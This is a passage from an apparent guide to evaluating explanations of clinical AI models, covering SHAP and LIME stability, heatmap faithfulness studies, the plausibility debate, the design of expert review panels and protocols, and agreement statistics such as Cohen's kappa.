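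In another version, Qureshi and colleagues added a little random noise to each patient's record and summed the resulting changes in all the contributions. The total change averaged 0.04 to 0.07 for LIME and 0.013 or less for SHAP. They didn't restrict the noise to medically possible changes, so the results don't show how the explanations would respond to a real change in a patient.

Retraining a model may change its explanations because it may change how the model works. Suppose the ward team trains its model five times on slightly different samples of past patients. The five models all give the invented patient about 34%, but respiratory rate gets 12, 5, 14, 6 and 11 points, and lactate makes up the difference. Each chart may be faithful to its own model. The variation means the data don't determine how to divide the credit between two inputs that tend to rise together, so a doctor shouldn't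 read much into a difference such as 12 points against 8.

Jin and colleagues trained each of their networks five times, changing only the random starting weights. On brain scans, Grad-CAM's ΔAUPC averaged 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Grad-CAM could do fairly well on one network and almost no better than chance on another, so a supplier who retrains a model should test its explanations again.

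Stability is no proof of faithfulness, because a program that printed "respiratory rate, +12" for every patient would be perfectly stable.

### When methods disagree

Developers often run two explanation methods and are reassured when they agree. Qureshi and colleagues compared how LIME and SHAP ranked the most important inputs of the same random forest, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.66 for early diabetes, 0.46 for caesarean births, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for diabetic eye disease. For the last two, a clinician would often have seen quite different inputs ranked as most important, depending on which method the developer used.

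Explanation methods can disagree and still be correct. The invented patient's respiratory rate has at least three correct numbers. It adds 10 points when it is the model's only input, removing it from the full record takes away 14, and its Shapley value is 12. Each number measures something different about the same model. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, a 2026 review, found that many studies report "feature importance" without making clear what they measured. SHAP estimates how much an input contributed to one patient's prediction. Permutation importance, the other common method in those studies, measures how much worse the model performs over all patients when that input is shuffled.

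Two methods can agree and both be wrong, for instance if both assume that the inputs are independent. When two methods rank the inputs differently, the reviewer should first check that they measure the same thing. If they do, a deletion test on many patients can show which ranking fits the model better, although the test tends to favour a method that replaces deleted inputs the same way it does.

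### Sixteen heatmap methods on two tasks

Jin and colleagues made truthfulness, their word for faithfulness, one of the five criteria in their Clinical XAI Guidelines. They drew up the guidelines with the help of a study of 30 neurosurgeons, then used them to assess 16 common heatmap methods on two tasks. These were grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour, as lower or higher grade, and detecting tears in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. Both tasks used several types of MRI scan for each patient.

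| Criterion | What it requires | Verdict on the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Clinicians can read it without technical knowledge | Met |
| Clinical relevance | It fits how clinicians reason about the case | Partly met |
| Truthfulness | It reflects how the model decides | Not met |
| Informative plausibility | Sensible explanations go with right predictions, and odd ones with wrong predictions | Not met |
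| Computational efficiency | It arrives in time to be useful | Mostly met |

The heatmaps only partly met the criterion of clinical relevance because they show where to look but don't describe what is there. Grad-CAM took less than a second per brain scan, while a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling took more than half an hour.

On the brain scans, five methods had a ΔAUPC of about 0.5, well above chance, and the worst had −0.03. On the knee scans, where the team tested 12 of the methods, every score lay between −0.05 and 0.00, so the heatmaps were no better than random ones. Methods that did well on one task did not reliably do well on the other.

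Jin and colleagues also generated artificial brain tumours with known correct explanations. The tumour's shape on one type of scan always indicated its grade, and they confirmed that the network relied on that type alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best method, Guided BackProp, scored 0.49. LIME, one of the five best on the real brain scans, scored 0.05. Guided BackProp was also joint first in the deletion test on real brain scans, yet it is one of the two methods that failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. A supplier that reports only one faithfulness test may have chosen one that its method passes.

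To assess informative plausibility, the researchers measured how much of each heatmap lay inside an outline of the tumour or the meniscus, giving more weight to the scan types the model depended on. For a method called occlusion, the median score on brain scans was 0.55 when the network was right and 0.24 when it was wrong, but the two ranges overlapped too much for a doctor to tell from the heatmap whether a given prediction was right. On knee scans, the median was 0.20 whether the network was right or wrong.

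The researchers set no threshold for truthfulness and acknowledge that the level needed may depend on the task. They conclude that no method was truthful on both tasks, though several did far better than chance on brain scans. The knee network was also mediocre, so there may have been less for its heatmaps to show.

These results are from 2022 and apply to convolutional networks. Many newer image models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) examines heatmaps for a transformer that reads three-dimensional breast MRI, using a public dataset of 1,022 scans. It describes earlier findings on medical transformers as inconsistent across tasks and architectures, and notes that a recent faithfulness study covered only two explanation methods and only two-dimensional images. A hospital that buys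 a newer model therefore needs test results for that model and task, because it can't assume that the failures found in 2022 still apply or that anyone has fixed them.

### Should plausibility count at all?

Plausibility was the most common of the 12 criteria in the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. Of 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and evaluated it with numbers, 68 measured plausibility.

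In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that nobody should choose or optimise explanation methods for plausibility, even if the explanations are already faithful. They point out that an explanation doesn't have to be plausible to be understandable. If a model identifies a bee by the flower it is sitting on, a heatmap of the flower with a caption saying so is clear, even though no person would identify a bee that way.

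Their main worry is what they call a misleading explanation, a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction. If developers make all explanations more plausible, they also make the explanations of wrong predictions more plausible, and users will accept more errors. Suppose a doctor accepts a share p of the model's predictions and decides the rest alone. If the explanations are equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong, then

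team accuracy = p × model's accuracy + (1 − p) × doctor's accuracy

If the model is right 85% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time and p = 0.7, the team is right 83.5% of the time. No value of p raises this above 85%, so the doctor would do at least as well by always following the model.

The result changes if the explanations help the doctor to tell right predictions from wrong ones. If the doctor accepts 90% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones, and is right in 80% of the cases decided alone, the team's accuracy is

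0.85 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) + 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.905

which is better than either could do alone. What matters is therefore the difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions.

The three researchers support the argument with data from 35 neurosurgeons, who rated how well heatmaps matched their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.5 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the AI and 3.8 when it didn't. This fits the claim that plausible explanations persuade, but surgeons may have rated the heatmap more kindly because they already agreed with the AI. The researchers also found that the more plausible of the 16 heatmap methods produced more misleading explanations. This is partly because a method that scores higher for plausibility on every scan also scores higher on the scans the model gets wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the methods differed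 in truthfulness, so the comparison doesn't fully test a claim about faithful explanations.

Other papers defend plausibility. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people rely partly on plausibility to make sense of an explanation, so an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps plausibility among its criteria because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) goes furthest, calling plausibility necessary for every purpose of explainable AI.

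That last claim is too strong. A developer looking for faults needs to see a heatmap that highlights printed text on a scan, even if it looks odd. Acceptance is also a poor reason to want plausible explanations if the prediction is wrong. Intelligibility is a better reason, because a busy doctor may well not understand an unfamiliar pattern, but the bee example suggests that a caption can sometimes solve this.

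*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that measures of plausibility compare an explanation with prior knowledge, which is independent of the model. This is a good reason not to use plausibility as a test of faithfulness. Once an explanation has passed a faithfulness test, however, its plausibility becomes informative, because reviewers who find it absurd have learned something about the model. Similarly, Jin, Li and Hamarneh would measure plausibility to see whether it helps users catch errors or biases, but would not reward a method for a high score. A review panel can apply this by recording plausibility separately and never adding it to an overall quality score.

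### False hope for individual patients

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues more broadly that, for decisions about a single patient, current methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency and reduced bias that people expect from explanations. It recommends rigorous validation of the model instead. The user often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for that patient, and falls back on intuition. For example, a doctor who sees a red patch over the lower right lung will probably assume that the network used the same signs there that a doctor would.

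They still accept that explanations can help people understand a model's behaviour in general. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. A single pixel has no meaning on its own, so a heatmap that highlights a kidney doesn't show whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. The inputs in a health record have clear meanings. If an explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a clinician can consider whether it is reasonable to rely on them. Doctors are also used to weighing conflicting test results, and can treat an explanation as one more piece of evidence. A doctor who notices something odd in one patient's explanation may uncover a fault that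 affects many other patients.

Cinà and colleagues answer the objection that explanations are sometimes wrong by arguing that every technology can fail, and that users can work with one if they know how it fails. They also recommend using a simple, transparent model whenever possible.

Their distinction between images and records is sound, but it answers only part of the objection. The invented patient's doctor knows what "lactate, +8" refers to, whereas nobody could say exactly what a red patch refers to. But knowing what lactate is doesn't tell the doctor whether the model added 8 points for it. Cinà and colleagues suggest that a clinician might distrust a prediction because the explanation shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. That is good practice if the explanation is faithful, but if it isn't, the doctor may discard a prediction that took the result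 fully into account.

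## Setting up an expert review

Tests on the model can show that an explanation is faithful, but not that a doctor can use it. Clinicians have to judge that, and the team must set up the review so that they could find the explanation unhelpful. A friendly panel, easy cases or a vague question can each produce high ratings for a poor explanation.

### The claim

A testable claim specifies the explanation, the user, the decision and the comparison. "Clinicians find the explanation useful" is hard to test because almost no result would count against it. For the invented ward model, a testable claim might be that doctors covering the wards at night find the SHAP chart relevant and coherent when deciding whether to call the intensive care team, and rate it higher than a chart with shuffled numbers.

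Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, advise developers to specify the clinical scenario and the end users before choosing an explanation method. Only 30 of the 68 papers they reviewed named the intended users, and only three tested the explanations with them. They also warn that a one-off survey is weak evidence about users, because designers may ask irrelevant questions with no chance to correct them. A pilot with two or three doctors is an easy way to find such questions.

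### Who counts as an expert

The right experts are people who make the decision named in the claim. A professor of intensive care knows more medicine than most doctors on the night shift, but may dismiss a line of the explanation as obvious when a less experienced doctor needs it.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues divide knowledge into formal (gained through education), instrumental (through practice) and personal (through experience), and apply these categories separately to medicine and to AI. Of the 82 user studies they reviewed, 75 involved people with formal medical training and 56 included people with substantial practical experience. Only three examined how people who had lived with a condition responded to explanations about it. The reviewers had already excluded 18 other studies because the participants knew too little about the task, for example lay people judging breast cancer predictions.

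For most of the 116 groups of participants in the 82 studies, researchers didn't report what the participants knew about AI. This knowledge could affect the results. In the Pavia study of COVID-19 admissions, Bergomi and colleagues found that the three clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed with 70 to 80% of the predictions, compared with an average of 86% for all ten. Three clinicians are too few to prove much, but participants can answer a question about their AI experience in seconds.

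The review should also record each reviewer's clinical experience, because its effect is unpredictable. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found one study in which senior doctors outperformed juniors, one in which residents outperformed specialists when they had no explanations, and one with no significant difference.

The people who built the system should not rate it. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) makes this a condition of a properly controlled experiment. Developers may also apply different standards from clinicians. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, which summarises the Zurich research by Bienefeld and colleagues, reports that developers treat the training data as the source of truth, while clinicians prioritise the individual patient's context. Recruiting reviewers from a second hospital is a further safeguard. Bergomi and colleagues' ten volunteers all worked at the hospital that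 had supplied the patients' data, so they may have shared local habits that the model had learned.

### How many reviewers

The studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed averaged 34.5 participants, but a few large studies raise that figure. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those reported the sample size as a limitation. Panels for medical images are smaller still. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found a median of 10 clinicians per study across 51 studies, one of which had a single clinician.

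The table shows how panel size affects two things a team might want to know. In each row, 80% of the panel approve of an explanation. The third column gives the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of approval rates among all such clinicians that would be consistent with this result. The last column concerns a fault that one clinician in ten would notice.

| Reviewers | Approve | 95% confidence interval | Chance that somebody notices the fault |
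|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% | 41% |
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% | 65% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% | 88% |

With five reviewers, the team can't even tell whether most clinicians would approve. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and require at least 20 for their lowest-risk category. They borrowed these limits from other fields and admit that the limits are somewhat arbitrary, but the table suggests they are reasonable. The rule partly explains their finding that about 60% of studies had a high risk of bias.

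Adding cases does not make up for a shortage of reviewers. If ten clinicians each rate ten patients, the study has 100 ratings, but they reflect the opinions of only ten people.

### Which cases

A random sample of ward patients would contain few informative cases. If 5% of patients deteriorate, a sample of 20 would include about one who does. The team should choose cases by type and make sure that some predictions are wrong. Without wrong predictions, the review cannot show whether an explanation helps clinicians notice errors or leads them to accept them. Only 11 of the 51 imaging studies considered this kind of risk, and only six designed an explicit test of it.

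In the Pavia study, half of the predictions were wrong and the clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. But a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, so a reviewer who accepted it may simply have disagreed with a colleague.

A single risk prediction is not clearly right or wrong. Of all patients accurately predicted to have a 34% risk of deteriorating, about two thirds will not deteriorate. It is clearer to sort cases by whether the model raised an alarm and whether the patient then deteriorated. Someone should also read the notes for each apparent false alarm, since the patient may have stayed well only because staff treated them in time.

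Rare presentations need to be selected deliberately, for the same reason as wrong predictions. For the ward model, they would include a patient with lung disease who always breathes 24 times a minute, and one whose lactate is high because of metformin. An explanation that suits ordinary patients may mislead a doctor about these two.

The team should also record how difficult each case is. Interviews in the Pavia study suggested that the wrongly predicted cases were much harder to judge, so the high agreement with wrong predictions may have been due to the difficulty of the cases as well as trust in the model. Only 11 of the 82 user studies took difficulty into account. Most of these did so when selecting cases, for example by using scores from other clinicians, and the rest asked participants how difficult the cases were.

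The overall approval rate in a review depends on how many of the selected cases the model got wrong. Suppose reviewers approve of 90% of explanations when the model is right and 40% when it is wrong. If half of the predictions in the review are wrong, overall approval is 65%. On a ward where a tenth are wrong, it would be 85%. The team should report the approval rates for right and wrong predictions separately.

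Each reviewer should see the cases in a different random order, so that tiredness and practice do not affect one kind of case more than another. Bergomi and colleagues instead put the correct predictions first, to stop early errors from turning the clinicians against the explanations. But this meant the clinicians saw every wrong prediction when they had more practice and perhaps less patience. Practice cases followed by a random order would be better. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive care doctors worked through four practice cases before the 12 in the main experiment.

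### What to compare the explanation with

If doctors see the ward model's risk and its chart together, any high marks they give may be for the risk rather than the chart. Showing some cases with only the prediction makes it possible to tell what the chart adds. The prescribing experiment had four conditions: no advice, information about what other doctors had done, the AI's advice, and the AI's advice with an explanation. Including other doctors' decisions helps separate the effect of AI from that of any second opinion. Each doctor experienced all four conditions with different patients, so a generous or severe doctor affected every condition.

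Comparing two explanation methods shows which one clinicians prefer. This helps a hospital that has to choose between them, but it cannot show that either is good enough.

The hardest test is a placebo, a deliberately meaningless explanation. For the invented patient, it could be "The risk is 34% because the model calculated it from the patient's record". If reviewers rate this as highly as the real explanation, they are responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content.

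In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues split 30 people into three groups, which used a nutrition adviser with no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one. They concluded that placebos may produce similar levels of trust to real explanations, but with about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference. Similarly, in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, only about half of the papers that compared explanations with none or with a placebo found a gain in trust.

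A placebo can also be a real explanation taken from a different case. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's error was. All of them saw a SHAP chart, and some also saw a written explanation for either that case or a different one. They were right 48% of the time with the matching text, 46% with the mismatched text and 45% with no text. They were more confident with the matching text than with none, and their confidence did not differ clearly between the two texts.

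For a chart, the simplest placebo keeps the inputs and shuffles their numbers. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test with ten cases. Experts first checked that no shuffled explanation happened to describe a rare but plausible patient, and the doctors did not know that the explanations were faulty. For the invented patient, shuffling could give

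10 (average) + 8 (respiratory rate) + 4 (lactate) + 12 (length of stay) = 34

The chart's total is still correct, so a panel that marks the chart down has read the individual numbers carefully. But the doctors notice this chart because it looks medically odd. They would miss a false chart that made medical sense, so this comparison does not replace the faithfulness tests.

### What reviewers see, and when

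Reviewers should not know which method produced an explanation, because they may favour one that is familiar, as two of the Dutch clinicians admitted about SHAP. Removing the method's name may not be enough, because a decision tree still looks different from a bar chart. To compare the content of two methods' explanations, the team should draw both in the same format.

The word "AI" can influence ratings. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, each doctor reviewed eight cases, four of them with arrows pointing to the finding. The researchers attributed the advice to an AI model for some doctors and to an experienced radiologist for others. Each doctor saw only one label, because a doctor who saw both might have adjusted the ratings to fit an opinion of AI.

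Reviewers also should not know what happened to the patient. Someone who knows that the patient collapsed three hours later will find every warning sign obvious, and will probably approve of any chart that mentions one. The record should therefore stop at the moment of the prediction and contain everything the doctor knew then.

Before seeing the prediction, each reviewer should write down the next step they would take and how confident they are in it. Bergomi and colleagues asked clinicians about agreement only after they had seen the predictions and all three explanations, so the researchers could not tell what any single explanation had changed. They recommend collecting decisions before and after each explanation. In the insulin study, doctors first chose a dose on their own, then chose again after seeing the AI's dose, and again after seeing the explanation.

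With this procedure, people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already committed to. They also get a second look at the case, which might change their minds without any help from the chart, so the cases without an explanation should include a second look too.

### Three rating instruments

CLIX-M, the checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, has 14 items under four headings: purpose, clinical attributes, decision attributes and model attributes. Clinicians rate the three clinical attributes, and data scientists handle most of the rest, such as the consistency of the explanations and possible bias in the model.

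| Clinical attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain relevance | Very irrelevant | Irrelevant | Relevant | Very relevant |
| Coherence | Very incoherent | Incoherent | Coherent | Very coherent |
| Actionability | Not actionable | Slightly actionable | Actionable | Highly actionable |

Brankovic and colleagues warn that the sum of the three attribute scores is meaningful only as an overall impression of usability. A chart rated very relevant, very coherent and not actionable scores 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, the same as a chart rated 3 on every attribute, although only the second helps a doctor to act. Scores also aren't comparable across attributes, since a 2 is unfavourable for relevance but mildly favourable for actionability.

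In the checklist, "coherence" means plausibility. It also has an item called correctness, but for images Brankovic and colleagues suggest measuring this by hit rate and overlap, which also measure plausibility. None of the 14 items explicitly requires a deletion test or anything similar, so a team can complete the checklist without showing that its explanations accurately describe the model.

CLIX-M is provisional, and Brankovic and colleagues plan a wider consensus process. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* gives it at least 80% in most domains of a standard tool for appraising guidelines. Those scores reflect how well they developed and presented the checklist, and do not show that highly rated explanations help patients. A statement that a study followed CLIX-M is also uninformative without the ratings. *Exploring the potential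 of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, on predicting blood glucose, describes a review by practising clinicians and a literature search, and concludes that the model's patterns reflect mechanisms and not coincidence. Clinicians can say that a pattern fits a known mechanism, but their agreement can't rule out coincidence.

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from *Measures for explainable AI*, consists of seven statements that users rate from 1 to 5 after working with a system, such as that the explanation "has sufficient detail" or "is useful to my goals". The scale measures whether people feel that they understand, but the paper notes that they can feel satisfied while their understanding is piecemeal or wrong. To check understanding, a team could have doctors predict the model's output for a new patient and explain their prediction.

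Consistent answers to such a scale do not show that it measures what it is meant to measure. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which presented an earlier version of the scale, distinguishes consistency between items from validity and treats validity as the urgent question. Answers to separate questions may also reflect a single general impression. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), explanations that people rated highly for one quality, such as feasibility or trust, usually scored well on the others. Bergomi and colleagues adapted only two statements from the scale, to avoid overwhelming clinicians with questions about every case.

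*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) introduced the System Causability Scale for quickly assessing an explanation or the screen that presents it. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum divided by 50. A doctor in Ottawa tried it on a well-known calculator of heart disease risk, and his or her ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. The score is not a percentage, because the lowest possible value is 0.2. A user who is neutral about every statement gives 0.6.

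Some of the statements concern the software, such as "I could change the level of detail on demand". Another is "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". A SHAP chart shows nothing about causes in the patient, so a doctor who strongly agrees may have misread the chart. The answer still raises the score. Holzinger and colleagues themselves caution that the steps between ratings may not be equal, which makes adding up the ratings questionable. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the scale's design favours brevity over absolute validity.

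The three CLIX-M ratings are the best starting point for a clinical review because they are about the medical task and keep the attributes separate. They need to be paired with a free-text question, since a developer cannot tell from a rating of 2 what to change.

### Whether reviewers confer

Suppose five doctors rate the relevance of the line "length of stay, +4". Four give it a 1, and the fifth gives it a 4 because a long stay raises the possibility of a hospital-acquired infection. The review method determines how that disagreement is handled.

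In independent rating, the doctors never discuss the case. The fifth doctor's rating of 4 stays in the data, and the team can measure how closely the doctors agreed. But unless the fifth doctor wrote down a reason, the 4 looks like an error or an eccentric opinion.

In the **Delphi method**, the doctors answer a questionnaire separately. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the ratings and reasons, and they rate again, usually for two or three rounds. If one doctor notices an infection that the other four missed, they can learn about it without knowing who raised it, so seniority carries less weight. Disagreement normally shrinks over the rounds, which can happen because doctors are persuaded, because they give in to the majority, or because dissenters stop replying.

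In the **nominal group technique**, the doctors meet and first write down their views in silence. They then take turns presenting one point at a time until the list is complete. The group discusses the points to clarify them, and everyone votes in private. Taking turns lets a quiet doctor speak before a senior one can dominate the discussion. The group quickly learns why its members disagree, but the private vote can't undo the influence of a forceful colleague during the discussion.

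Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, used a two-round Delphi study to decide what makes a good explanation in health AI. Of the 135 people they invited, 39 took part. These were clinicians, AI developers and a smaller number of theorists, such as psychologists and philosophers. In the first round, participants rated the importance of 21 attributes from 1 to 7. The second round kept the 17 attributes that more than 70% of participants had rated 5 or above, and added one new suggestion. The nine attributes that reached 80% in this round were classed as "important and critical", and the other nine as "desirable but not essential".

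Only 18 people took part in both rounds. Seven answered only the first and 14 only the second, so nearly half of the 32 people in the second round were new. The ratings could therefore have changed because people reconsidered or because different people were answering. The paper describes a revised list for the second round but does not mention showing participants the group's earlier ratings, which is how a Delphi panel learns from its disagreements.

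The percentages also look more exact than they are. The gap between "comprehensible" at 94% and "faithful" at 84% is three people. "Causal" got only 72%, but the comments show that several developers doubted whether causal explanations were feasible, which is different from thinking them unimportant. Kyrimi and colleagues concluded that causality should count as critical wherever it is achievable. That may be sensible, but it is their interpretation and not the panel's vote. They also wrote their final definition of an explanation from comments on the second round, so the panel never rated it.

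None of the 17 invited regulators replied, and patients were not invited. The list is a good source of questions for a review, but it reflects the priorities of the people who answered.

A Delphi study suits tasks where a group must agree on criteria. When the task is to judge particular explanations, disagreement is part of the result, so the reviewers should first rate independently. A nominal group can then discuss the cases they disagreed on most. The team should keep the original ratings as the main result and report any later changes separately.

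### A specimen protocol for the ward model

This protocol tests the claim about night doctors and the SHAP chart. All its details are invented, and it assumes that the chart has already passed the faithfulness tests.

| Choice | Protocol |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | 24 doctors who cover wards at night, from three hospitals, none involved in building the model. They report their years of experience and their knowledge of AI. |
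| Cases | 24 past patients: six correct alarms, six false alarms, six missed deteriorations and six patients correctly rated as low risk. Three of each six are unusual presentations. |
| Comparisons | Each doctor sees eight cases with the risk alone, eight with the real chart and eight with a shuffled chart. |
| Allocation | Three groups of eight doctors rotate through the conditions, so that every case appears in every condition. |
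| Order | Three practice cases, then the 24 in a different random order for each doctor, over two sittings. |
| Blinding | The screen shows neither the method's name nor the patient's outcome. Doctors know that some charts may be faulty, but not which. |
| Conferring | None until every doctor has finished. |

For each case, the doctor follows the same steps:

1. Read the record up to the moment of the prediction, then write down the next step, confidence in it and the difficulty of the case.
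2. See the risk, with or without a chart, and write down the next step and confidence again.
3. If there is a chart, rate it as a whole for relevance, coherence and actionability on the CLIX-M scales.
4. Say whether the chart prompted a check, helped in accepting or rejecting the risk, or pointed to a treatable cause.
5. Write down anything wrong or missing.

The doctors rate the whole chart because a line such as respiratory rate is about as relevant with 8 points as with 12, so ratings of single lines could hardly distinguish a real chart from a shuffled one. When doctors see only the risk, they have no chart to rate, so the comparison between the chart and the risk alone depends on the next steps and confidence they write down.

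When all the ratings are in, eight of the doctors meet as a nominal group to discuss the six cases with the widest spread of ratings. The organisers then tell every participant which charts they shuffled.

The team writes down its standard for success before recruiting anyone. For example, at least 75% of ratings of the real charts must be 3 or 4 for both relevance and coherence, and this must hold separately for correct alarms and false alarms. The real charts must also be rated clearly higher than the shuffled ones, or the claim fails, however high the ratings are.

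## Analysing the experts' ratings

In the specimen protocol, 24 doctors each rate eight real charts, which gives 192 ratings for each attribute. Suppose the relevance ratings come out like this.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Share rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real charts | 10 | 32 | 90 | 60 | 78% |
| Correct alarms only | 1 | 3 | 20 | 24 | 92% |
| False alarms only | 5 | 12 | 21 | 10 | 65% |

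The team had required at least 75% for correct alarms and for false alarms separately, so the claim fails even though the overall figure is 78%.

Ratings like these are ordinal, which means that a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4. A mean treats the steps as equal, so it should be reported only with the counts. Neither the counts nor the median, the middle rating, depend on equal steps, but the median here is 3 both for all charts and for false alarms, so it would hide the failure.

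The 192 ratings come from only 24 doctors, so the team should compare real and shuffled charts within each doctor's ratings first. For each doctor, they should subtract the share of shuffled charts rated 3 or 4 from the share of real charts rated 3 or 4. If the 24 differences average 25 percentage points with a standard deviation of 30, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 38 points. A statistician might instead fit a mixed-effects ordinal model, which allows for both generous doctors and easy cases.

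These summaries show how much the doctors approved of the charts. They don't show whether the doctors approved of the same ones.

### Cohen's kappa for two clinicians

Suppose two clinicians each judge whether 50 explanations are actionable.

| | Second says actionable | Second says not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First says actionable** | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| **First says not** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 44 | 6 | 50 |

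They agree on 42 of the 50, so raw agreement is 84%. But two people who answered at random would also agree sometimes, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each clinician says "actionable" for 88% of the explanations and "not" for 12%. If they gave those answers in random order, they would agree on

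pₑ = 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.789

and therefore

κ = (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.24

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here because the ratings are one-sided. Chance alone would give 79% agreement, and the clinicians reached 84%, only 5 of the 21 percentage points possible above chance. If they had agreed on 21 "actionable" and 21 "not" and still split 4 and 4 on the rest, raw agreement would again be 84%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

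Kappa can also be low in real data when two raters agree on most cases but give nearly all of them the same rating. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who judged whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. For the left eyes, they agreed on 88% of the dogs, nearly always on "yes", but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the "yes" and "no" counts without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

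Statisticians often call this a paradox, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes kappa's sensitivity to prevalence as the major concern about it. But the low value is still a fair warning about reliability. In *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024) distinguish agreement, or how close the ratings are, from reliability, or how well the ratings tell one case from another. The two clinicians mostly gave the same answer, but each rejected six explanations and only two of those were the same. The 84% agreement is somewhat reassuring for a hospital that wants to know whether doctors generally accept the explanations, but a developer who wants to use the rejections to decide which explanations to repair should pay more attention to the kappa of 0.24.

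### What to report beside kappa

The most useful addition is the table of counts, since a reader can calculate everything else from it. Agreement on each answer is also easy to understand. With a for the number of joint "actionable" ratings, d for the joint "not" ratings, and b and c for the two kinds of split, the formulas are

agreement on "actionable" = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 80 / 88 = 91%

agreement on "not" = 2d / (2d + b + c) = 4 / 12 = 33%

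For the dogs' left eyes, Kowalska and colleagues found 94% agreement on "yes" and 22% on "no".

Kappa also needs a confidence interval. For the 50 explanations, the interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.62, so the data are compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and considerable agreement beyond chance.

Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for one-sided ratings. With two categories it equals 2pₒ − 1, which is 0.68 here. This is raw agreement on a different scale, so it adds little to the 84%. They also mention Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would give 0.80. A team should name its statistic in the protocol, because if it chose after seeing the ratings, it could report 0.24, 0.68 or 0.80 for the same two clinicians.

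Verbal labels add to the problem because they differ between scales. The specialists' agreement of 0.18 counts as "slight" on one popular scale and "poor" on two others. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against using such scales at all.

### Weighted kappa for ordered ratings

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. On a four-point scale, a 3 against a 4 would count as much as a 1 against a 4. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily:

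κ_w = 1 − (Σ vⱼₖ pⱼₖ) / (Σ vⱼₖ pⱼ qₖ)

Here pⱼₖ is the share of explanations that the first clinician rates j and the second rates k, pⱼ is the share of the first clinician's ratings that are j, and qₖ is the share of the second clinician's ratings that are k. The weight vⱼₖ is |j − k| for linear weights and (j − k)² for quadratic weights. The top of the fraction is the average disagreement observed, and the bottom is the average disagreement expected by chance.

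Suppose the same two clinicians had used the four-point actionability scale from CLIX-M, neither had given a 1, and the 84% came from counting ratings of 3 and 4 as "actionable".

| | Second: 2 | Second: 3 | Second: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: 2** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **First: 3** | 3 | 14 | 7 |
| **First: 4** | 1 | 7 | 12 |

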